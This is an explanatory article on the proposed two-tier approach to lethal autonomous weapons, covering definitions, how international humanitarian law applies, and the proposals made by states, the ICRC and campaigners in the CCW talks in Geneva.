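# The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons: banning some systems and regulating the rest to keep humans in control

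## What is an autonomous weapon, and what are the two tiers?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and strikes targets without human intervention. Newspapers and campaigners often call such weapons "killer robots". Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss rules for them under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Many of those governments favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban some autonomous weapons outright, and the second would impose duties and limits on all the others. Supporters want the two tiers together to keep people in control of force and to make armies obey international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, which limits how the parties to a conflict may fight and whom and what they may attack.

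### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does after activation, whatever it looks like. The Geneva talks use nearly the same test for lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. From 2024 to 2026 the chair of the talks circulated successive drafts of possible rules, which delegates call the rolling text. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening as it does so. (GGE stands for Group of Governmental Experts, the body that holds the talks, and "engage" means attack.) To identify a target is to classify something the sensors have detected as the kind of thing the weapon should attack. To select it is to settle on that particular object. An older formula includes only selecting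 and engaging, and legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) discusses it alongside the chair's.

The word "lethal" barely narrows the definition. The December 2025 draft covers a weapon even if an army can use it merely to damage equipment. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), from Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, treats the word as unnecessary because lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a feature of the weapon itself. The definition does not require artificial intelligence either. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a sensor and a stored list of signals can be enough for some autonomous weapons. A person always sets the target parameters beforehand, including in the example below, and this does not exclude a weapon from the definition.

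### One launch, step by step

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Some models home in on radar pulses, the best known being Israel's Harpy. Suppose an air force wants to use one of these to open a route through enemy air defences.

Intercepted signals suggest to the planning staff that the enemy has anti-aircraft radars somewhere in a valley. A commander decides to attack them, judges that this munition suits the job, and approves a search area and a time window. Technicians load the target profile, which is the sensor pattern that the weapon will treat as a target. In this case, it is a library of radar signals, each with its frequency and pulse rhythm. Someone on the staff should ask what else transmits in the valley and who lives there. People make all of these weighty choices,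 but they may have no further part in the attack after a crew launches the munition.

The munition reaches the valley and circles. Its receiver picks up a transmission, and the software compares it with the library. The transmission comes from a weather radar and matches nothing, so the munition keeps circling. Twenty minutes later another transmission does match, and the machine has identified a target. If two matching radars are transmitting at once, the software selects one by a rule that engineers wrote long before, such as "take the stronger signal". The munition then dives at the source and explodes. If nothing matches before the time window closes, it ditches or blows itself up, depending on the model.

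So the crew knew in advance that the munition would hit a radar of a certain type if one transmitted in that valley, but not which radar, at what minute or on which hillside. For Article 36, the key feature of autonomous weapons is that sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of the strike after people have done their part.

The gap matters because the situation in the valley can change. Many air-defence radars are mounted on trucks, so a crew could drive one into a school yard half an hour after the launch. The receiver would detect the radar's pulses but not the school. A pilot with a camera might see the school and call off the attack.

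### Degrees of human involvement

With most armed drones, by contrast, a pilot at a remote station watches the video, chooses the target and fires. Any autonomy the drone has is used for flying. Other weapons find and propose targets themselves but fire only when a person approves each strike. People in the field call this having a "human in the loop". With a "human on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The easiest way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the weapon will fire if the person does nothing.

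| Weapon | Who chooses the target | If the person does nothing | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | No attack | No |
| Weapon that needs approval for each strike | Software proposes, a person decides | No attack | No |
| Supervised weapon | Software, while a person watches and can stop it | The attack goes ahead | Yes |
| Radar-seeking munition without a live link | Software, after launch | The attack goes ahead | Yes |

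Supervised weapons are hard to classify. A person who can press a stop button has more control than a crew that has already launched its munition, and the rules should take that into account. But a supervised weapon can still identify, select and strike targets without human action, so it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 of 2023, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, also counts supervised weapons as autonomous. The stop button gives a person less control when there is less time to use it, and it may give very little when the weapon is responding to a missile a few seconds away.

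Many weapons also have a switch that moves them from one row to another. On 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks told delegates that what counts is what a system can do, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. States went on arguing about the exact wording, but on the chair's reading, a gun that can fire by itself counts as autonomous even if its makers meant a sailor to approve each burst.

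Guided missiles are also difficult to classify, since many of them steer themselves at the end of their flight. A 2021 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS describes two-stage munitions in which a carrier releases smaller munitions over a cluster of targets selected by human operators, and each small munition then picks its own target within the cluster. In the same statement, the chair distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have themselves determined, such as one particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses from a class still meets the definition. The radar-seeking munition clearly does so, because its crew chose a kind of radar and a valley but no particular radars.

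Decision-support systems are software that proposes targets or actions to people, who then decide on the attack. They can go badly wrong, but they are not autonomous weapons because they do not fire anything.

### The legal terms

Three rules of IHL govern any attack, including the one in the valley. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. The radar is an easy case. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that watches over IHL, lists military radars with tanks and warships as military objectives by nature, meaning they are military in themselves. The paper contrasts them with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. An autonomous weapon sent after the bus might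 arrive once it has returned to purely civilian use, when attacking it would be unlawful. That danger is much smaller with a radar.

The rule of proportionality applies to the school yard. Attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. They have to weigh the two at a given place and time, and the munition measures neither. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a better hour or a smaller warhead, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. A crew with no link to the munition has to take nearly all of those steps before launch, for everything that might happen in the valley during the time window.

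A legal review comes much earlier. Before adopting a weapon, a state checks whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances. For the radar-seeking munition, reviewers would want to know how often the receiver mistakes a civilian transmitter for a military one, and whether the munition stays within its search area.

Meaningful human control is a looser idea, with no agreed legal definition. It requires people to understand, direct and be answerable for each use of force to a degree that makes their control more than nominal. An officer who orders a launch without knowing which signals are in the library has only nominal control. An officer who knows the library, the valley and the likely traffic there has much more control, though theorists disagree about whether it is enough. The December 2025 draft instead uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement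 and control".

### The two tiers

In the final week of the expert talks, Switzerland's delegate described the approach as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). One rule from each tier of the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) illustrates the approach.

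That draft's first tier barred the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires in the circumstances. The radar-seeking munition would be barred if it had no boundary on its search area, three days' endurance and software that added new signals to its own library in flight, because no commander could predict what it would hit or where. The ban depends on circumstances, so the same airframe might be unlawful to use in one operation and lawful in another.

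The second-tier rule applies to the munition as the air force used it. Under the draft, states should ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. In the valley, those limits are one family of radars, perhaps forty minutes, an area bounded by a line on the map, and a single strike, since the munition has only one warhead. The diplomatic drafting deliberately makes the first-tier rule a prohibition and the second something that states "should" do.

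The two-tier approach splits the field because both simpler answers have problems. The definition covers weapons regardless of what they shoot at, so a total ban would include the air-defence guns that navies have used for decades. The American Phalanx, which entered service around 1980, can in its automatic mode detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire without waiting for anyone. It exists because a sea-skimming missile leaves a crew only seconds to respond, and giving it up would put the sailors aboard at greater risk. Weapons with some autonomy also have a long history. CNAS traces the American part of it back eight decades, to weapons such as the Bat, a radar-guided glide bomb that US forces used against ships in 1945. Some people even argue that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with IHL, a view that Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal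 Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) records alongside the ethical objections.

The other simple answer is to make no new rule. IHL would still apply to autonomous weapons, as it does to any weapon, but each state would have to work out for itself what IHL requires of a machine that chooses its own targets, such as how large an area it may search, how long it may fly and how much supervision it needs. Russia wants this. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held in September 2026, its delegate said that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

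The two-tier approach takes something from each side, and its value depends on where the line between the tiers is drawn. Olivia Le Poidevin's Reuters report *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) describes the talks as being about banning lethal autonomous weapons systems that do not comply with existing international law and regulating the others. On that description, the first tier bans only weapons that are already illegal, and a sceptic may fairly ask what it adds. The ICRC wants a longer list of bans that includes anti-personnel autonomous weapons, whose target profiles represent people. A longer list would do more to protect civilians if the states that build these weapons accepted it, but those states have the most reason to refuse.

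### The forum in Geneva

Their refusal matters so much because the CCW's parties decide by consensus. In practice, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a single member's dissent is enough to reject a proposal. The convention is a framework to which states attach protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be one more. It has 128 parties, and the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* stresses that they include all the major military powers, which some other weapons treaties lack. The United States, Russia and China can therefore each block a rule, but any rule the parties adopt has the support of all three, or at least no objection from them.

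The Group of Governmental Experts is the body in which CCW states discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces it to three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, after which the parties set up the formal group, which began work in 2017. Every party to the convention may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. The group decides by consensus, which has sometimes limited what it could produce. Its 2020 session, which ran into April 2021, ended without agreement on a substantive report, and the chair published a summary instead.

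In 2023 the parties gave the group a narrower job. It had to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate repeated in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) from a later meeting of the parties. Elements are building blocks for possible rules, and "without prejudging its nature" lets states work on the same text whether or not they want a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the work and wrote the rolling text, over ten days of formal meetings a year.

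In September 2026, the group adopted its elements by consensus as a non-binding text, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November, the CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, gave the group two more years to develop an instrument. The conference did not settle whether that instrument will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

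## What does the law of war already forbid and require?

Governments have repeatedly affirmed, in Geneva and at the UN General Assembly, that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what it requires of someone who launches one. The two-tier approach depends on those requirements, because diplomats took much of the first tier's wording from decades-old rules.

### Treaty, custom and the states outside the treaty

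Most of the detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Russia, China, Britain and France have joined it. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not, although all five are parties to the CCW.

Those five still have obligations under customary law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally binding. Custom can bind a state that has signed no treaty. IHL now also changes mainly through custom, a shift that Mantilla's *From Treaty to Custom* dates to 1977. After the contested negotiations over the Additional Protocols, governments and lawyers mostly stopped revising treaties and argued instead that existing treaty rules had become custom. The ICRC published the best-known list of customary rules in 2005, and its position paper *Autonomous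 Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) relies on the list throughout.

| Rule | Additional Protocol I | ICRC's list of custom |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons that cause unnecessary suffering | Article 35 | Rule 70 |
| No weapons that are indiscriminate by nature | Article 51(4) | Rule 71 |
| No indiscriminate attacks | Article 51(4) and (5) | Rules 11 to 13 |
| No disproportionate attacks | Article 51(5) | Rule 14 |
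| Precautions in attack | Article 57 | Rules 15 to 21 |
| No attacks on people who surrender or are incapacitated | Article 41 | Rule 47 |
| Legal review of new weapons | Article 36 | No rule |

If the list is right, a state outside the protocol is exempt only from the rule in the last row. The United States doubts parts of the list, and in 2006 its government lawyers complained that the ICRC had often inferred a binding rule from too little state practice. But the United States accepts the core bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, and it has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

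The gap is wider on points of detail, such as what attackers must do when in doubt. Additional Protocol I requires them to presume that a person is a civilian, and that a normally civilian object such as a school is not in military use. The ICRC words the general rule more loosely, saying that attackers must assess whether there are enough indications to warrant an attack. If a weapon gives each match a confidence score, this difference could affect how high engineers set the threshold for a strike.

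### Unlawful by nature and unlawful in use

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as IHL requires. Germany's V-2 rocket, which could miss its aim point by kilometres, is a common example of the first defect, and a contagious germ is an example of the second. An attack with a lawful weapon can also be indiscriminate, if the person using it chooses a place, time or method in which it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

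Whether an attack with an autonomous weapon is indiscriminate can depend on where the weapon is used. Suppose a munition's software recognises 99 out of 100 troop carriers and mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a troop carrier. Over a stretch of desert with ten carriers and no lorries, everything it matches is a lawful target. Over a main road with the same ten carriers and a thousand lorries, it will match about ten carriers and about ten lorries. The weapon's error rates are the same in both places, but about half of its matches on the road are civilian. The ICRC, which also uses troop carriers as its example, treats an attack as indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes.

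The law of war bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but that ban can be read strictly or narrowly. Under the ICRC's strict test, users must be able to employ a weapon lawfully in all of its normal or expected circumstances. A munition that is lawful to use in an empty desert but not on busy roads would fail if an army bought it for use on busy roads. The phrase that the Geneva expert group agreed in 2023, which refers to weapons "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL", invites a much narrower reading, under which the same munition would pass because it can be used lawfully in the desert. Hardly any weapon would then be unlawful by nature, since an army can use almost anything lawfully against a lone tank in an empty plain. The size of the first tier, which covers banned systems, depends heavily on which reading states adopt.

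Even under the strict test, a reviewer has several things to check, and a weapon can fail on any of them. The target profile must describe only things that meet the legal definition of a military objective. The sensor must detect the features in the profile, the software must match them reliably, and the warhead must land where the software sends it. The ICRC thinks that weapons whose behaviour changes after launch through machine learning are likely to fail the test, because their users cannot foresee what the weapons will do.

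*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, applies the same idea in a tool for governments. It contains fictional operations on land, at sea and in the air, set in two wars, one between two invented states and the other between a state and an armed group. Users can vary the civilian presence, the quality of the intelligence and the state of communications, each of which has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. A legal adviser can test one weapon against all three versions and see whether the legal conclusion changes. The compendium gives no legal conclusions of its own, so it cannot settle a dispute between two advisers who reach different ones.

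The ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering restricts autonomous weapons much less. It concerns what a weapon does to a soldier's body, not how the soldier was selected as a target. It does not prohibit an autonomous gun that fires ordinary bullets, but it does prohibit one that carries a laser designed to blind people, just as it would if a human were the gunner.

### The rules on attacks

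Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective. The crew in the valley aimed at any radar of a certain family inside a boundary. The ICRC would accept this only if the crew made sure that whatever triggered the strike would be a military objective at that moment. In its view, someone who activates an autonomous weapon against military vehicles without knowing what else might trigger it has already launched an indiscriminate attack.

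Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", but does not settle whether a munition that can strike six times makes one attack or six, or whether an attack starts at launch or when the software finds a match. The ICRC argues that each strike on a different target is a separate attack, and that all of them start at activation. It draws support from the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the attacker's duties from the moment someone lays the mine.

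Before activating the weapon, the commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC says this is possible only with strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. Other lawyers disagree about where an attack begins and ends. If the munition's whole flight counted as one attack, a commander could try to justify one strike with poor results by pointing to five with good ones.

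Proportionality raises the same problem. Ten Western states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they weigh civilian harm against the advantage from an attack "as a whole", and the US military manual sets out a similar approach. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong to one concerted operation. If several munitions attack linked radars in a single air-defence system, the value of destroying each radar depends partly on destroying the others, and the commander may take that into account. But each strike needs its own justification when a munition roams around attacking whatever targets it finds.

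Article 57 also requires precautions, but only feasible ones, meaning those that are practicable in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors. The duty covers the choice of weapon, so an army cannot avoid the other precautions by choosing a weapon that makes them impossible. In the ICRC's reading, if a piloted drone was available and its pilot could have seen the radar move into the school yard, Article 57 may have obliged the commander to use the drone. Fitting the munition with a self-destruct timer does not by itself satisfy the duty.

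The feasibility condition also makes Article 57 less useful to critics of autonomy. If the enemy is jamming radio links, a piloted drone may not be practicable, and the article then gives little reason to reject the autonomous munition. It may even favour the autonomous munition, since one that hits only the radar is a better precaution than a salvo of unguided shells. Russia's delegate made a similar but more general claim to a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that LAWS could reduce harmful effects from the standpoint of IHL, but he gave no example.

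### People who surrender or are wounded

Article 41 protects anyone the enemy recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. This covers prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people too badly hurt to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape.

This rule is hard for machines to apply because a soldier lowering a rifle to surrender and one raising a rifle to fire may briefly produce similar sensor readings. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards enemy lines for treatment, and can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

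Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that an artillery crew firing from twenty kilometres away cannot see a raised hand either, and that IHL does not ban artillery. This is partly right, since Article 41 protects people whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise, as hors de combat. But an artillery crew picks where and when its shells land, so someone can warn it that the enemy there has surrendered. A crew whose munition will select a person an hour later does not know who that will be, so it cannot check whether that person has surrendered.

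Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks that swarms of weapons unable to recognise surrender could break this rule, depending on how an army used them. It does not claim that existing law bans anti-personnel autonomous weapons as a category, but it asks states for a new ban because it cannot easily picture a realistic combat use against people without a significant risk of violations.

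### Legal review and the Martens clause

Article 36 requires a state to review a weapon's legality from the time the state begins to study or develop it, before any of the rules on attacks apply. The state must look for any ban on using the weapon "in some or all circumstances", which confirms that a weapon can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. The review therefore includes identifying the settings in which the army must not use it.

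Autonomy complicates the review. The ICRC argues that a reviewer has to understand and predict a weapon's behaviour before approving it, and that the weapon needs a new review if a change affects how it selects or attacks targets. A munition with a fixed library of signals could therefore need a new review when technicians add a signal that alters how it picks targets, and the review of software that keeps learning in the field might never be finished.

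A good legal review would stop an unlawful weapon before any army fielded it, which is much of what the first tier's bans are meant to do. But each state judges its own weapons by its own reading of the law. Article 36 does not require it to publish the result, and other states have no right to check. The ICRC therefore calls reviews essential but says they cannot replace agreed international limits.

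In cases that no treaty covers, the Martens clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It is named after the Russian diplomat who introduced it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The CCW's preamble contains a version of the clause, so the five states outside Additional Protocol I have accepted it too. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS repeated it.

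Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause can do. On a modest reading, it means that the absence of a treaty does not make a weapon lawful. Some campaigners argue that handing life-and-death choices to a machine offends public conscience, and that the clause therefore already forbids it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice praised the clause as a way of keeping up with military technology, but did not derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from it. The clause is therefore unlikely to produce a ban on a radar-seeking drone. It is a better argument for writing a new rule than for assuming that one already exists. The ICRC's position paper bases its legal case on more specific rules instead of the clause.

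### Does the law require a human decision?

The ICRC argues that IHL presupposes human judgement. Article 57 puts its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and states and armed groups can act only through people. The assessments the law requires are also hard to express as numbers. In the position paper's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for his own gain remains protected from attack, but if he does it to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in the fighting and soldiers may attack him while he does so. Sensors would record the same theft in both cases. The ICRC concludes that software can match a signal against a library, but a person must judge whether the match is good enough for the particular attack and must answer for that judgement.

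On the opposing view, IHL governs results. Attackers must not aim at civilians or cause excessive harm, but they may choose how to comply. The wording of Article 57 gives this view some support, because one paragraph names human planners but the next, on cancelling an attack, names nobody. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, even supporters of a treaty point out that the core principles date from a time when only humans could make these judgements. The drafters in 1977 therefore assumed a human attacker, but that assumption is weaker than an explicit requirement. The Pentagon's law of war manual starts from the same premise as the ICRC, that the duties fall on persons and not on weapons, but concludes that a weapon need not be able to make legal judgements as long as a person uses it lawfully.

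Mines are strong evidence that the law of war does not require a person to approve every strike. A mine explodes when something touches it or comes near, and nobody decides on that particular explosion. The ICRC itself calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Yet states regulated automatic sea mines in 1907 without banning them all, and did much the same for landmines in 1980 and 1996. The 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. If the law had always required a human decision for each strike, all of these weapons would have been unlawful from the start.

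The ICRC does not make that claim. It holds that a human being always decides to launch and must judge the lawfulness of everything that could follow, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. If tests showed that a munition made fewer mistakes than the best pilots, someone who thinks IHL regulates only results could take this as close to decisive. The ICRC would still want the commander to judge whether the munition suited the place and time of the attack. One of the UNIDIR compendium's standard questions is whether an autonomous weapon would be at least as reliable in complying with the law as a non-autonomous one. A yes would be enough for people who look only at results, but not for the ICRC.

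In 2019 the states in the expert group agreed that human judgement is "essential" for ensuring that the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems complies with international humanitarian law. They also agreed that interaction between people and machines could take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could therefore accept the principle while having people exercise much of that judgement during the weapon's design. The existing rules provide good grounds for requiring a human assessment before launch, but weaker grounds for requiring continuous supervision afterwards, because the duty to call off an attack depends on what is feasible and on what becomes apparent to the attacker.

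### Would the first tier only repeat existing law?

The December 2025 draft barred the use of LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are "inherently indiscriminate" or are "otherwise incapable" of lawful use. Critics can fairly object that this forbids nothing new, since it takes no weapon away from states that obey IHL and would not restrain those that ignore it. The ICRC partly agrees. In August 2026 comments on the July draft report, it said that the ban on LAWS with unforeseeable effects put an existing prohibition into practical form, and it asked for further provisions so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL.

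Supporters reply that a written rule brings clarity, which states do need. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that the consultations for UNIDIR's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* traced many disagreements about LAWS to much older disputes over what IHL means, which autonomy makes worse. But two governments that disagree about what IHL requires will also disagree about which weapons cannot comply with it. Repeating the general standard does not bring them closer, whereas a rule about a specific feature of weapons might.

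The Government of the Netherlands describes the CCW as built on the general bans on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects, so in a sense every protocol repeats those bans. The useful protocols add a test that people can apply. Before 1995, governments disagreed about whether the general bans covered lasers that blind. The protocol adopted that year settled the matter for its parties by outlawing laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. An earlier protocol bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays cannot detect. An engineer can check a weapon against either rule, but "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" is a legal conclusion that a reviewer must reach without a similar test.

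A better argument for a new ban is that it could cover development, production and transfer, as the 1997 mine treaty does, and so stop an unlawful weapon before anyone fired it. The existing general rules mostly govern use. Article 36 requires a state to review a weapon but does not expressly forbid it to build or sell one that fails. The Arms Trade Treaty restricts some sales, but the United States and Russia are not parties. The December draft's ban on incapable weapons covered only use, while the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would also cover development.

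A binding protocol would also matter to the states outside Additional Protocol I. If it included a duty of legal review, the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye could take on by treaty an obligation that they may not have under custom. On the last day of the expert talks in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that the paragraphs using the word "must" reflected only obligations that each state already had, according to the United Nations transcript. She asked for the record to show that Türkiye did not accept them as settled custom and would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. These reservations suggest Türkiye thought that even restating the law might add to its obligations.

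## Who proposed the two tiers, and what does each proposal put in them?

Campaigners, the ICRC and several groups of states worked towards a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons between 2018 and 2023. The CCW already had a protocol with a similar structure, which bans some mines and restricts others. Most of the proposals combine bans with duties, but a weapon that one proposal forbids can be acceptable under another.

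### The mines protocol as a model

The CCW's amended Protocol II, which states adopted in 1996, covers landmines and booby-traps. It bans anti-personnel mines that ordinary metal detectors cannot find. A technical annex requires these mines to produce a signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron in one piece. The protocol also bans mines designed to explode when someone uses a mine detector nearby.

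Armies may use other mines under certain conditions. If they lay anti-personnel mines by hand, they must normally mark, fence and watch the minefield, or use mines that destroy and disable themselves. Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must always be able to destroy and disable themselves. At least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

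The law on mines is close to what the two-tier approach would do with autonomous weapons. It bans some mines because of their design and sets limits on place, time and supervision for the others. The fence around a minefield is roughly equivalent to the boundary on a loitering munition's search area, and a mine's self-destruct timer to the munition's time window.

The expert group's mandates included considering "the example of existing protocols" but did not name one. The mines protocol is encouraging for supporters of two tiers because the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel all joined it, while none of them joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. But many governments found the protocol so weak that they went outside the CCW to write that treaty. The protocol's bans also work partly because anyone with a detector and a reference piece of iron can check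 compliance, and few of the bans that states have proposed for autonomous weapons are that easy to check.

### From a total ban to a split

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that started its campaign in 2013, first demanded a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons". Its founders had future machines in mind and treated automatic naval guns as their forerunners. A total ban became harder to defend as governments and the ICRC settled on definitions that also cover weapons already in service. By late 2019 the coalition had outlined a treaty that would prohibit some weapons and require states to keep meaningful human control over the rest.

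Diplomats had already combined the two tiers in one of four options in the expert group's 2018 report, according to Digital Watch. That option was a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The others were a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, and no further legal measures.

The group could not choose between them, so it agreed on principles. It affirmed ten in 2018 and added one in 2019, when the CCW's parties endorsed all eleven. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to these weapons, humans remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should assess risks and review new weapons. States should also consider how the technology might help them comply with the law, and the technology should not be anthropomorphised.

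None of the eleven principles bans a weapon, but in its 2019 report the group said that states must not use autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. States had therefore agreed on the content of a minimal first tier before most of them spoke of tiers. They still disagreed about whether this tier needed a new rule and whether that rule should prohibit anything more.

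The ICRC had urged states to agree on limits since 2015. On 12 May 2021 it said which ones it wanted, in three recommendations:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose design or use leaves people unable to understand, predict and explain their effects well enough;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that people design or use to apply force against persons;
- limits on the design and use of every other autonomous weapon.

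The ICRC wanted both bans and the rules for other autonomous weapons to be binding law. Both bans cover weapons "designed or used" in the forbidden way, so the ban on targeting people would also apply if an army used an autonomous anti-vehicle weapon against soldiers.

Defense One (2021) quoted Paul Scharre of CNAS, who called the ICRC's position nuanced and thought it included ideas from advocacy groups, some of which wanted a total ban, and from the US government, which stressed compliance with existing law. He expected many states to look to it for guidance. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the recommendations in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, noting that no recent treaty prohibiting or regulating weapons had come about without the ICRC's active engagement.

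States followed with proposals within months. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that an informal Group of 10 (seven Latin American states, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone) asked for a new CCW protocol banning fully autonomous weapons and anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Austria wanted binding rules separating unacceptable systems from those states would accept "within agreed limits". France and Germany circulated an outline in September.

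Anand and Puscas (2023) wrote in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a comparison for UNIDIR, that the two-tier approach was "gaining widespread support". States, the ICRC and campaigners have between them proposed three versions of the first tier.

### A first tier of weapons that cannot obey existing law

The narrowest version bans only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Its most detailed statement is *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*, which Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in March 2023. Five of the draft's seven articles set out regulatory measures, and one contains the bans.

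The first article prohibits designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to spread terror among them, to carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop an autonomous weapon only if people can anticipate and control its effects as the rules of distinction and proportionality require.

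Because of the word "invariably", a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would pass that clause, although it would probably fail the requirement that people can control its effects. That requirement is the most demanding part of the article and resembles the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. However, the ICRC wanted a new prohibition, while the draft articles derive theirs from existing law. Under the last article, the text does not create any legal obligation.

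The regulatory articles cover the three rules on attacks, then accountability. A combatant may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether this is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what alternatives customary military practice offers, and how urgent the situation is. Before an attack, commanders should consider, among other things, how many civilians and military targets the area is likely to contain. The draft also says that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution if it would spare civilians. No other major proposal emphasizes the possible benefits of these weapons as much.

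In 2022 these six states had offered only a restatement of IHL with non-binding principles and good practices. The title of their 2023 proposal included "prohibitions and other regulatory measures", so they had accepted the two-part structure while still rejecting new law. Poland soon joined them, and the version submitted in 2025 had eleven sponsors, with the addition of Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, according to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

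The expert group's May 2023 report used much the same structure, this time with the consent of every state present. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group adopted it at the end of its second session. The report ruled out weapons that cannot comply with international law. For the others, it said states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and train the operators. The report was not binding, and on a narrow reading its ban would cover hardly any weapons.

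### A first tier of weapons outside human control

France and Germany drew the line elsewhere in a 2021 outline, which would ban systems that operate outside a responsible human chain of command and control. In July 2022 they submitted a paper with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Finland and others (2022) asked the expert group to seek consensus on what it explicitly called the two-tier approach. Italy later also appeared as a sponsor in the group's list of documents.

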